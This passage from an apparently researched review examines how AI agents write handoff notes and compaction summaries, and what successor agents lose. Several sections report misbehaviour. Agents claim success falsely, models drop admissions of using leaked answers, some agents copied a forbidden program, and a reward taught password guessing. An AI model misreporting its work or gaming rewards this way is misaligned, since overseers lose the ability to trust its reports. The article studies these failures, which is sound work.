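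Anthropic's documents show that parts of the mechanism exist in the training of coding agents. In September, the company reported that Mythos 5.1 often reasoned about how its work would be graded, even when its instructions didn't mention grading. At the start of reinforcement learning, it did so in most of the longer coding episodes. Anthropic doesn't think this usually leads to gaming the score. In a different part of the training, however, some tasks had accidentally rewarded models for guessing passwords, and the habit spread to tasks without that reward. A habit learned from a badly designed reward for reports could plausibly spread in the same way.

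In another of Anthropic's tests, from June, models could come across leaked answers while solving a problem. When the instructions said that using leaked answers was cheating, all the Claude models became less likely to mention in their final explanation that they had used them. This fits the idea that models avoid admissions that could count against them, though it doesn't show that training taught them to.

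A competing explanation is that the agent has failed to detect that its code is broken, so it reports success even if it has no incentive to exaggerate. This is consistent with Tang and colleagues' data, in which false reports and faulty code occurred in the same session 1.2 times as often as chance would predict. It is also consistent with the four cases in which Wang and colleagues found that a model had never run its final code.

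But ignorance can't explain every false claim. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, a small model, Qwen3.6, declared that its research agent was complete and all citations worked, even though the model had received scores of 5 out of 100 and feedback that no citations matched in the previous round. In Anthropic's summary test, the models could also see the failures, but the older ones usually left them out.

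The falling rates at Anthropic are evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis, that more reinforcement learning inevitably makes reports less honest, but are compatible with a weaker version in which this happens unless developers deliberately train for honesty. None of this evidence isolates the effect of the reward. To do so, Yang and colleagues propose training models on the same tasks with and without feedback on the accuracy of each claim, then comparing their reports.

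### Reports that carry their evidence

Yang and colleagues propose tying each claim of success to the evidence for it. The agent should report which version of the work the claim is about, under what conditions it checked the claim, and which record supports it. It should list separately any checks it has not yet made. The rewrites below apply this rule to three of the reports described earlier. The third closely follows a rewrite by Yang and colleagues.

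| Original claim | Claim with its evidence | Still to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The service is "deployed and healthy" | I uploaded the fix. The last health check passed, but for an older version. | Whether the new version is running |
| "All clean" | Biome checked 236 files and applied no fixes. | Whether Biome found problems that it did not fix |
| The plugin should start normally | The plugin started in 19 milliseconds with a stand-in for the real program. | Whether it starts in the real program |

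Each version reports what was actually accomplished and makes its limits clear. The separate list matters most when another person or agent takes over, because they are unlikely to repeat a check that the notes describe as finished.

This format should work best when an agent has good evidence for one thing and claims another. To write down which version passed the health check, the agent would have to look, and might catch the mistake. The format is less likely to help with missing work, the largest group of false claims. The agent that overlooked the second set of controls could truthfully have cited a successful build, and it would not have listed those controls as unchecked because it hadn't found them. That error would be easier to catch if the report also listed each part of the original request, with evidence that it was finished. Somebody still has to read the evidence and judge whether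 it supports the claim, as with the source links in NYU Langone's clinical drafts.

An agent that gets credit only for avoiding false statements could also learn to say very little, or to hedge everything. One agent in the SWE-chat sessions reported adding explanatory pop-ups in seven places, but had missed one of them, a chart button. Deleting the whole claim would have removed the error, but also the useful information about the other six. Yang and colleagues suggest testing evaluators with three reports on the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. All three should get the same score for the work, and the accurate report should get the best score for reporting.

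A detector could check reports before they reach the user, or supply feedback for training. Training a model against the detector might teach it to phrase false claims in ways the detector misses. Yang and colleagues propose all of this but have not yet tested whether developers who receive such reports catch more mistakes, or whether they skip the list of pending checks when the first line looks reassuring.

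## Another agent taking over from the notes

Notes are easier to test on another agent than on developers. Researchers stop an agent partway through a task, give its notes to a second agent and see whether the second agent finishes the task.

Having another agent take over from the notes tests them more directly than a rating does, because an omission counts only if it affects the work. A physician who rates a note for completeness has to guess what the next doctor will need, whereas an agent that takes over without something important has to find it again or fail.

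*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models condense the history of unfinished tasks to about a tenth of its length. Another agent, the same one for each kind of task, then continued from each summary. This agent had solved every task in all three uninterrupted attempts, but it finished only 56.7% of them from the summaries. Claude Opus 5's summaries led to the highest rate, 68.5%. The agent could take no more steps than the original run had needed, which may explain some of the failures. Failed runs were 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work when the summary omitted something critical.

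A successor agent is still a poor stand-in for a person, because it can read an entire log at once, which few developers would do, and it can't call a colleague. Finishing the task also doesn't show that anyone understands the result. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 people built a web version of tic-tac-toe, some with a coding agent and some with a chatbot that left the coding to them. They then answered questions about their code and had to extend it without the agent. Among those who had used the agent, novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well.

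How useful a summary is also depends on what the reader has to do with it. *Is Summary Useful or Not?* (2023) had people use summaries for three tasks, and automatic quality scores predicted usefulness well only when the task was answering questions. A note that helps an agent finish a repair may not help a developer decide whether to accept the repair.

### The cost of rediscovery

KC and Budathoki define handoff debt as the extra work a successor does because the handoff fails to convey what the first agent knew. They measure it by the number of events, counting each action the agent takes and each result it gets back. They also count the total tokens the model reads during the takeover, including text it rereads at later steps.

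Their June 2026 study used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the collection Xu and colleagues also used. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, started each task. The researchers froze its files at up to three points: after its first change to the program's code, after its first test result following a change, and after its first change in response to a failed test. Only 31 runs reached the last of these, which left 181 stopping points in all. At each one, a successor received the original task, the files and one of the following:

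- **Nothing more.** The successor had to work out what had happened from the files.
- **The full log.** This contained the first agent's commands, their results and its failed attempts.
- **A summary note.** Qwen wrote it in free prose from the log.
- **A structured note.** A program filled in the changed files and the last test result, and Qwen filled in the rest, including the errors seen and what to do next.

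Qwen itself, Google's Gemma and Mistral's Devstral each took the successor's role. All three had instructions to check the first agent's claims against the files.

| Solved, with median events | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Files only | 46.4%, 99 | 42.5%, 49 | 34.3%, 175 |
| Full log | 52.5%, 41 | 49.2%, 21 | 49.2%, 73 |
| Summary note | 51.4%, 53 | 44.2%, 33 | 43.6%, 123 |
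| Structured note | 50.8%, 55 | 43.6%, 39 | 44.8%, 125 |

Both kinds of note reduced every successor's work, measured in events, by 20% to 46%. The reduction held when the researchers repeated 40 of the takeovers three times each, and when they used Gemma and Devstral as the first agent.

The evidence that notes help successors solve more tasks is weaker. Notes produced statistically significant gains only for Devstral, while the full log did so for all three models. However, KC and Budathoki treated the 181 stopping points as independent, although they came from only 75 tasks, and did not adjust for making nine comparisons. The full-log gains for Qwen (P = .035) and Gemma (P = .029) might not be significant after correcting for either problem.

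Much of Devstral's gain from summary notes came from leaving finished work alone. At 61 of the 181 stopping points, the first agent had already fixed the problem. Devstral kept the fix intact in 47 of those cases with only the files and in 60 with a summary. That difference accounts for 13 of the 17 additional tasks it solved with summaries. On the 110 unfinished tasks with no new damage, the summary raised its total only from 15 to 18. An accurate statement that the work is finished may be one of the most valuable things a note can contain.

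### What 31 runs can show

The advantage of notes should be greatest after a failed test, which the files don't record. The solved rates for Qwen taking over from Qwen appear to fit this:

| Solved by Qwen | Files only | Full log | Summary note | Structured note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the first test result (75 runs) | 48.0% | 56.0% | 53.3% | 54.7% |
| After an edit that followed a failure (31 runs) | 35.5% | 48.4% | 45.2% | 45.2% |

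In the group of 31 tasks, each task is worth 3.2 percentage points, so the percentages correspond to 11, 15, 14 and 14 solved tasks. Even if the rise from 11 to 15 with the full log came from four more tasks being solved and none being lost, which is the most favorable case, a standard test for paired results would give P = .125.

The larger group isn't much more informative. Qwen solved 40 tasks with one kind of note and 41 with the other, compared with 36 from the files alone, and gains of four or five tasks can't reach significance on this test either. The full log's gain of six could, but only if Qwen still solved every task it had solved from the files alone. The one-task difference between summary and structured notes is too small to show which is better.

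Solved rates for the other two successors give the idea mixed support. After a failure, notes raised Devstral's solved rate from 19.4% to between 35% and 39%, but Gemma did no better with a structured note and slightly worse with a summary. The effort figures support the idea more clearly. With only the files, all three successors needed the most events when they took over after a failure.

### A short note or the whole log

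Notes were about a ninth as long as the full log at the start of a takeover, but that advantage didn't always last:

| Median tokens read in the whole takeover | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Files only | 1,630,000 | 738,000 | 3,940,000 |
| Full log | 811,000 | 300,000 | 1,660,000 |
| Summary note | 602,000 | 319,000 | 2,300,000 |
| Structured note | 660,000 | 317,000 | 2,300,000 |

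Only Qwen read less with notes than with the log. Devstral read about 39% more because it took many more steps and reread the accumulated text at each one. These totals also exclude the work of writing the notes. The full log was therefore a reasonable choice for tasks of this size. The case for notes gets stronger as tasks get longer. The longest opening prompt with a log was already 471,000 characters, compared with 33,000 for structured notes.

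Each format failed in at least one case. In a task from pytest, a testing tool, Qwen succeeded with the log or the summary but failed with the structured note, which didn't make clear whether the last test had passed. In a task from Sphinx, a tool for producing documentation, only the structured note led to a solution. It identified the bug and the relevant test, and included the first agent's doubts about its own partial fix. Each condition ran only once, so luck may explain some of these differences. KC and Budathoki also saw successors trust the first agent's interpretation too much and pursue an unproductive approach as a result.

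Summary and structured notes otherwise differed by only one or two solved tasks out of 181 for every successor. The structured notes may have had an unfair advantage, because one field the program filled in was a label such as "unresolved; needs completion", and the paper doesn't explain how the program determined it. If the label came from the benchmark's hidden tests, those notes contained information the first agent could not have known.

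### Finding the evidence and continuing the work

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested structured notes on six receiving models in October. Its benchmark, HSC-Bench, has 1,039 tasks and measures two abilities separately.

In 300 tasks, an agent has taken ten steps toward fixing a real software problem, and the receiver must recover the evidence by naming the lines of code that matter. Li and colleagues compare its answer with lines that annotators marked, using an F1 score as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do. In one task, GPT-5.4 named 44 lines, including 41 of the 55 marked, and scored 2 × 41 ÷ (44 + 55), or 0.83, though average scores were far lower.

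The other 739 tasks are synthetic and test whether the receiver continues the work correctly. For example, a user may have settled on a plan and then changed the region it applies to, or an agent may have already updated the address on an order. The receiver handles the remaining messages and fills in a report. Each task has 8 to 17 yes-or-no checks, such as whether the report keeps the agreed plan and drops the old region. Li and colleagues report the average share of checks passed and the share of tasks in which the receiver passed every check.

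GPT-4.1 wrote the structured notes, which listed facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. For comparison, the agents taking over were given the end of the original transcript, cut to the same length as the notes.

| Transcript ending → structured note | Evidence (F1) | Average checks passed | Tasks with every check passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.075 → 0.229 | 89.7% → 92.8% | 44.7% → 52.1% |
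| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.121 → 0.263 | 87.2% → 91.1% | 41.1% → 50.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.033 → 0.189 | 85.3% → 89.5% | 35.0% → 47.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.089 → 0.250 | 86.7% → 89.8% | 36.7% → 47.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 0.147 → 0.261 | 78.0% → 85.8% | 30.7% → 42.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.031 → 0.192 | 82.8% → 79.5% | 27.5% → 36.5% |

Structured notes helped all six models find evidence, but they were compared with the end of the transcript, which was a weak baseline. In 217 of the 300 tasks, the first agent had come across a relevant file early on, but the end of the transcript mentioned no relevant files. The gains were largest in those tasks.

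Kimi K2 is the exception when continuing the work. Its average fell by 3.3 points because a 9.4-point drop on tool-use tasks outweighed a 6.1-point gain on conversations. It still passed every check in more tasks than before, so its scores on the remaining attempts must have fallen considerably.

For most other models, the gains depend on which checks are used. In a stricter analysis, the receiver also had to give the order's status correctly in the field for tool observations. Structured notes then increased the share of fully correct tasks only for GPT-5.4. The share fell by 4 to 10 percentage points for the other five models, though only Qwen's decline was statistically significant.

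Li and colleagues also compared structured notes with prose summaries as handoffs to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 passed 92.8% of checks with structured notes and 87.3% with summaries. Part of that gap came from the method, because the researchers had cut off many summaries to fit the length limit, and for some tasks the writer of the structured note knew which fields the final report would contain. In 429 tasks without either problem, structured notes still led by 3.0 points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 4.0). Labelled facts may be easier to copy into a form than prose is. That helps if the next job is to fill in a form, but the result is weaker evidence about repairing code, since none of the continuation tasks required the receiver to edit a file or run a test.

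GPT-5.4 passed every check in 57.9% of tasks when it had the full history, and in 85.3% when the researchers gave it the correct final state of the task instead. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in working out the current state from a series of events, which a good note could do for the receiver. But an accurate note doesn't guarantee the right action. In one task, the note recorded that the previous agent had already updated a delivery address, but DeepSeek and Qwen updated it again. Such repetitions were rare. In 19 tasks where both the note and the end of the transcript clearly recorded the update, the receiver repeated it in two of 114 attempts with notes and in none with the transcript.

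### Switching between a cheap model and a strong one

A developer might start with a cheap model and switch to a stronger one when it gets stuck, or have the strong model do the hard part and the cheap one finish. In August 2026, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues at Amazon Web Services tested both directions on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks in *The Handoff Tax*. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

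The receiver always inherited the edited files. It also received the full history, a summary by either the outgoing or the incoming model, or no history at all. The results are averages over seven switching points and include only tasks that were still running at the switch:

| From cheap to strong | Claude: solved, cost | GPT: solved, cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap model alone | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 |
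| Strong model alone | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 |
| Switch with full history | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 |
| Switch with cheap model's summary | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 |
| Switch with strong model's summary | 69.6%, $0.98 | 68.8%, $0.43 |
| Switch with files only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 |
| Discard the work and restart with strong model | 79.2%, $0.90 | 83.7%, $0.51 |

Ganz and colleagues measure how much of the strong model's advantage survives a switch:

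Quality recovered = (solved after the switch − solved by cheap model) ÷ (solved by strong model − solved by cheap model)

With the full history, this was 47% for the Claude pair and 36% for the GPT pair. For Claude, discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus solved 10 percentage points more tasks than passing on the full history, and cost $0.71 less per task, even including the cost of Haiku's work. The restart figures are calculated from separate runs, but the gap is large.

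Handing over the full history costs more than handing over a summary because an agent rereads its history at every step, and after the switch it does so at the strong model's higher price. With Claude, each step cost 2.2 times as much with the full history as with the cheap model's summary, and with GPT 1.6 times as much. The number of steps was about the same.

The full history can also make the strong model work less well. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, found that models copy habits from the history they inherit. The larger of two Qwen models normally mentioned budgets and checked its work more often when shopping online. After it inherited the smaller model's history, it did both about as rarely as the smaller model. The smaller model picked up better habits from the larger one, such as writing more detailed product searches. These changes don't prove that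 copied habits caused the differences in performance, but the results across shopping, travel planning and web search fit that explanation:

| Later subtasks completed | Full history | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small Qwen to large Qwen | 23.7% | 29.9% |
| Large Qwen to small Qwen | 28.6% | 14.7% |

A warning does little to change this behavior. When Ganz and colleagues told Opus that a different model had done the earlier work, its solve rate rose only from 69.3% to 70.5%, and the cost rose slightly.

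In the opposite direction, from strong to cheap, the history was worth having:

| From strong to cheap | Claude: solved, cost | GPT: solved, cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap model alone | 54.6%, $0.41 | 63.6%, $0.05 |
| Strong model alone | 75.8%, $0.85 | 85.8%, $0.47 |
| Switch with full history | 65.6%, $0.51 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
| Switch with strong model's summary | 66.8%, $0.52 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
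| Switch with cheap model's summary | 63.7%, $0.53 | 80.4%, $0.42 |
| Switch with files only | 60.9%, $0.59 | 75.4%, $0.43 |

Without the strong model's history, the cheap model took 1.6 to 2 times as many steps as it did with the strong model's summary, presumably because it had to rediscover what the strong model had already found. The summary kept nearly all the benefit of the history here, but in Choi and colleagues' tests it lost about half. Summarizing may lose less in coding tasks because the edited files preserve much of the progress even when the summary omits it.

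### What the note should say, and to whom

The first two studies both support focusing notes largely on the current state of the work. In KC and Budathoki's study, that meant which files had changed, the last test result and whether the job was already finished. In Li and colleagues' study, it meant which decisions still stood and which actions the agent had already taken. *Switch-SWE* (2026) also supports this approach. Coding agents that switched back and forth between unfinished tasks had a solve rate 11.5 percentage points lower. Selecting the history relevant to the current task and adding a short summary of its state raised the completion rate by 5.5 to 15.5 points in one agent program.

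How much a note adds also depends on what the files already contain. When Chen and colleagues interrupted coding tasks a quarter of the way through, the successor solved 66.7% of them with the files alone and 64.0% with the files and a summary. When the interruption came three-quarters of the way through, adding a summary raised the figure from 71.9% to 86.1%. By then the files contained most of the edits, and Chen and colleagues argue that the successor needed the summary mainly for earlier decisions, rejected alternatives and next steps. In web research, where the evidence exists only in the history, summaries became less adequate as the work went on.

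Studies conflict on whether a successor should receive any history. KC and Budathoki found that giving it only the files was the worst option, while Ganz and colleagues found that this was the best way to continue from a cheap model (Haiku) to a strong one (Opus). The successor's ability relative to the first agent probably explains much of the difference. KC and Budathoki's successors were either the same model as the first agent or did worse than it when they had only the files, so they had more to learn from its work than Opus had from Haiku's. Ability doesn't explain everything, though. All six of Li and colleagues' successors did better with the full history than with a structured note, but the tasks mostly tested whether they remembered what had been agreed or done, and the history contained the answers.

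These results favor notes that keep observations apart from interpretations. An observation such as "This test fails with this error" is useful to any receiver and easy to check. An interpretation such as "The bug is in the date parser" may save a weaker model hours of work but could send a stronger one in the wrong direction. No study has directly tested the effect of separating the two, but the method in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) could be used to do so. Chu looked for permissions and restrictions in agents' handoff summaries that their records didn't support, then reran the successor with those sentences replaced by neutral filler. The planned test found no significant effect from unsupported restrictions (P = .58), and a later one found a fragile effect (P = .027).

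Studies agree less about what form the notes should take. Structured notes worked modestly better than prose in Li and colleagues' form-filling tasks and equally well in KC and Budathoki's coding tasks. Ganz and colleagues tested only prose, written after a brief request to summarize the work for another agent. Liu found that requiring a ledger of what an agent had confirmed, ruled out and left open did not help its successors. Headings can help a writer remember to include the last test result, but not a fact the writer never recorded or understood. Adding a searchable log to a short note could fill some of those gaps without making the successor reread everything at each step, but none of the three main studies tried this.

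## Notes written from earlier notes

Most studies of agents taking over from notes tested a single handoff, but long work can involve many. A patient may stay through a dozen shifts, and a coding agent may compact its history more than a dozen times during one task. If each writer works mainly from the previous note, information that one note leaves out can be lost for good. NYU Langone's tool, which summarized its own summaries, sometimes put real events in the wrong order.

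### How losses compound

If a doctor's note leaves out a patient's bad reaction to a drug, the next doctor can't recover it from that note. Later notes can include the reaction only if a doctor learns of it from another source, such as the chart or the patient, or if it happens again. *ConCise* (2026) makes the same argument with a theorem from information theory. A rewritten summary can hold no more information about an early fact than the summary it came from, unless someone comes across the fact again.

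In a hypothetical example, each note has a 90% chance of keeping any given item from the previous one. On average, the share of the original items that remains after n notes is 0.9ⁿ, which is 59% after five notes and 35% after ten.

Real losses are not independent, partly because some items are more likely to survive than others. If half the items always survive and the other half have an 80% chance of surviving each note, the first note still keeps 90% of the items on average. After five notes, an average of 66% of all items remain, but only 33% of the vulnerable half.

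Items can also disappear together. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) gave ten made-up facts about a project, such as a deadline for undoing a release, to an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, then deleted the file that contained them. The agent then read so much code that it had to compact its history 108 times. The first summary omitted all ten facts, which would happen about once in 1,024 trials if each fact had an independent, even chance of surviving. The facts were missing from 106 of the 108 summaries, and by the end the agent was searching its saved session files to reconstruct them.

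Mistakes can compound too. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) points out that a wrong entry can influence what an agent looks up next, which then shapes the next summary.

### A chain of agents in worlds with known rules

When a note on real work lacks something important, it is hard to tell whether the writer left it out or never knew it. Liu's November 2026 study avoids this problem by using small text-based worlds whose rules the experimenter knows. In one of the 56 worlds, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps without explaining how they work. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the player has first made one other move.

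Each attempt earns up to five marks for progress, and the fifth means that the agent has reached the goal. The layout and starting values change between attempts, so a list of winning moves is useless to the next player, but a rule always helps. Liu compared four main conditions:

- **Nothing handed over.** An agent makes one attempt with no information.
- **A chain of notes.** Eight agents make one attempt each. Each receives a note of at most 300 characters from the agent before, and writes the next one from that note and its own attempt.
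- **One agent with memory.** A single agent makes all eight attempts and keeps its whole history.
- **The designer's note.** An agent receives all the rules, also in 300 characters or fewer.

The chain and memory scores are averages over the last four attempts. The final column shows how much of what the single agent learned was missing from the chain, calculated as (memory − chain) ÷ (memory − nothing).

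| Mean marks out of 5 | Nothing | Chain | Memory | Designer's note | Learning lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% |

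With the designer's note, every model came close to full marks, so 300 characters were enough to explain each world. The notes helped, since every chain did much better than agents with no information. But all six models learned less in a chain than alone. For four of them, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent on its fourth attempt.

### Most of the loss came from rewriting notes

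A chain differs from a single agent in three ways: the agent changes, the history shrinks to 300 characters, and each writer sees only the last note and one attempt. Liu separated these effects with two more chains. In one, agents still played from a 300-character note, but the note's writer could read the full record of every earlier attempt. In the other, each agent received that record instead of a note.

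The table divides the loss on the ten worlds where each model lost most:

| Marks lost | Writing from the last note | Shortening once | Changing the agent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.08 | 0.72 | −0.49 | 1.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.82 | 0.82 | −0.05 | 2.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 2.03 |

Changing the agent did little or no harm, and Astra's new agents did slightly better than the one that had made all the attempts. Letting the writer read the full record recovered 82% of the loss for Astra and 70% for Sol, without making the note longer. It recovered only 40% for Terra, probably because a weaker model is also worse at summarizing a long record.

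These percentages may be somewhat high because Liu chose the worlds where the chain had fallen furthest behind. Some of those chains may have been unlucky, in which case almost any new run would have looked like an improvement. Using all 56 worlds avoids that problem. Across them, access to the record recovered 0.39 of Sol's 0.64 lost marks, or 61%, although the 95% confidence interval for the recovered marks is wide, at 0.15 to 0.64.

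### Observations nobody understands yet

Sol's chains of notes usually preserved correct rules but rarely added missing ones, which helps explain why reading the record matters so much. When a note stated a rule correctly, the next note did too in 89% of cases. When a rule was missing, the next note included it in only 14% of cases.

Liu's explanation is that a rule that takes several attempts to work out is at first only a set of scattered observations. A writer who doesn't yet know what an observation means has little reason to include it, and if it is left out, the next agent can't compare it with its own observations. The results fit this explanation. Sol lost 0.03 marks on worlds that the single agent solved within two attempts, but 1.01 on those it solved after the fourth attempt or never.

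The same thing could happen in a hospital. Suppose a patient has an unexplained fever on three nights, under three different doctors, and each fever begins two hours after a dose of the same antibiotic. A doctor who sees only one fever may not think the dose worth mentioning, so the handoff notes mention the fevers but not the doses. Someone who reads the chart could compare the times and suspect the drug.

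For unsolved problems, Liu recommends keeping the raw record and giving it to whoever writes the next note. Agents compact their history when it no longer fits in the context window, so the writer may have to search the record or read it in parts. If nobody can keep the record, a longer note is the next best choice. Raising the limit from 300 to 1,500 characters improved Sol's score on its ten worst worlds from 1.65 to 3.83, presumably because the notes had room for observations as well as conclusions. Asking the writer to record anything it couldn't explain did not help further. Liu does not claim that losses would be as large in real work, where the problems and records are very different.

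### Rules disappear while scores hold

Compaction can create the same kind of chain within a single task, because each new summary is written from a history that begins with the previous one. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026) measures what such summaries lose. One of its tests, ProgramBench, asks an agent to rebuild an existing program that it can run but whose code it can't read. The agent must not copy that program or use the internet, and its version must be original work. These three rules appear only in the opening message, which the first summary replaces.

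The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the instructions for writing summaries asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. This difference between models probably explains part of the rise over time. When the researchers forced compaction most often, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Opus 4.6 about five, so most of the late summaries came from models that omitted more rules.

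The tenth summary kept an average of 1.07 rules, compared with the 0.08 it would have kept if every summary had lost the same share of the remaining rules as the first did. This slower loss would be expected if some rules are much more likely to be kept than others, or if some models' summaries keep many more rules than others do.

Losing the rules had little visible effect on scores. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether they compacted after 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex was also stable on ProgramBench, but its score on a test of reproducing machine-learning research fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 with the most frequent compaction. Salle and colleagues used only a few tasks from each benchmark and ran each task twice per setting, so they could have missed modest effects.

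They argue that scores held up because the goal was fixed and the agent's progress was saved on disk. An agent that forgets which functions it has written can check the files. It can't learn from the code that the internet is off limits, but forgetting that rule may not lower its score, which depends mainly on whether the rebuilt program passes its tests. An agent that copies the original might even score higher. In these runs, the agents that cheated had started before their first compaction, so the results don't show that compaction caused cheating.

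The researchers also examined 269 instructions that developers gave in 44 real SWE-chat sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them. It omitted only 6.2% of requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of limits on what the agent could change. A developer who has told an agent not to change a file may therefore need to repeat the instruction after compaction. The study did not measure how often agents broke instructions that the summaries omitted.

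### In the files or only in the conversation

CompAct-Bench seems to contradict the finding that compaction barely affects scores. Even with the best model's summaries, the agent finished only 68.5% of the tasks it had always solved without compaction. But the benchmark's conditions were harsher, with tight limits on summary length and the number of steps. It also kept the user's original instructions word for word, so its failures mostly involve lost findings rather than lost rules.

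Much of the remaining conflict disappears when the results are grouped by where the progress was stored. Later interruptions did less harm in coding, where the files held most of the edits by then. In web research, where the evidence was only in the conversation, the average success rate fell from 52.9% to 34.6% when Chen and colleagues moved the interruption from a quarter to three-quarters of the way through. The edited files helped a great deal even without a summary. On coding tasks interrupted at the later point, an agent that started over with the same number of steps solved only 15.6%, less than a quarter of the rate with the files alone.

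Coding agents can also lose findings they haven't yet written into a file. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics program, an agent had found the cause of a bug and an existing function that would help fix it, but hadn't edited anything. Four of the twelve summaries left out the function, and the agent failed when it worked from any of those four. It spent about half of its eight remaining steps finding the function again.

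| What a summary leaves out | Where else it exists | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An edit to the program | In the files | The agent can reread it |
| A useful function it has found but not used | In the files, but hard to find | The agent searches again |
| A rejected answer to a research question | Only in the conversation | The agent may investigate it again |
| An instruction to leave something alone | Only in the conversation | The agent may never notice the loss |

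### When a guess becomes an answer

A summary can keep a fact but change how certain it appears. One CompAct-Bench question asked for the name of a girls' school that merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a new school with a Latin name. Just before compaction, the agent found Emmanuel College in Australia, formed in 1991 from St Ann's College and a boys' school. But Emmanuel is a Hebrew name, and in the original run the agent kept looking until it found Veritas College in South Africa, which gave the correct answer, the Convent of Our Lady of Mercy.

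One model's summary listed Emmanuel College under the heading "Answer Identified". The agent that continued from the summary made a brief check and submitted St Ann's College instead after two steps.

Several summaries kept the doubt by noting that Emmanuel was Hebrew, and agents working from them searched for longer, but most then settled on another wrong school. The summaries also included a requirement that the town be a former gold-rush town. The question never mentioned a gold rush; the first agent had introduced it in its own searches. Only two of the twelve summaries led to the right answer, one of them because the agent found a web page that reproduced the question.

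The opposite change, presenting a settled conclusion as open, can also hurt results. In another task, an agent had ruled out a medical article because it had eight authors and the question required seven. All twelve summaries included the mismatch, but eight left open whether the article might still be right. Agents failed with five of those eight and succeeded with all four of the others. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and the researchers picked the case because it was clear, so it is more useful as an example of the problem than as a measure of it.

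*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found a similar change in two products that turn conversations into stored memories for agents. In invented conversations, someone mentioned early on that a colleague, Alice, had become an administrator. Alice later lost that role, but the conversation never mentioned it. Both products stored the promotion as a plain fact with no sign that it might be out of date, and an agent then approved 69% to 75% of Alice's requests, including all those that needed administrator rights. When the conversation did mention that Alice had lost the role, both products updated the memory and the agent approved none of the requests she was no longer entitled to make.

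In a separate test, Kwon gave five models the same claim in different words. When told that Alice was an administrator, all five approved 81% of the requests. When told that she was "probably" one, the two Claude models approved none and the others approved 24% to 40%. These tests are small and artificial, but they show why dropping "probably" can matter as much as dropping a fact. This kind of loss seems especially common with casual conversation. According to *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), 55% of stored memories based on hearsay in conversations no longer showed how reliable the claim was, compared with 7% of those based on business email.

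### Making the record available is not enough

Salle and colleagues saved the full record to disk and told the agent where to find it, but found no improvement on any of their benchmarks. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research test fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The full record prevented much of the loss in Liu's experiment, possibly because Liu gave it directly to the writer, while Salle's agents had to decide to open it.

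Agents often don't read the notes available to them. In one of Saha's tests, an agent had a store of notes relevant to its task, tools for reading them and instructions to use them, but it never opened the store in 114 turns. When a program automatically inserted ten project facts after each compaction, all ten reached the agent every time, through 138 compactions, even though the final summary contained none of them. Saha tested a tool of his own design on very few runs, and the results don't prove that the agent used the facts it received. Still, for a short list of fixed rules, reinserting the original text is simple and doesn't depend on the summary.

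### Better summaries and a check against later steps

A better summarizer also helps. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) kept the same agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent's success rate on 200 real programming tasks ranged from 49.0% with the worst of three summarizers to 55.5% with the best. They then trained models jointly to write summaries and do the task, rewarding both only for final success. This raised scores by 4.9 to 6.7 points over the original models, though some of that gain must have come from ordinary practice at coding. The reward would not teach a model to preserve a rule that the tests don't check.

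Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, describe a way to check each summary before the agent depends on it:

1. When the history gets too long, one model starts summarizing it while the agent carries on working from the full text.
2. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has usually taken two to four more steps.
3. A judge, which is also a language model, compares the summary with those steps. It checks whether the summary contains the facts the agent has just used and supports the same plan.
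4. If something is missing or wrong, the program repairs the summary. The agent then continues from the summary and its latest steps.

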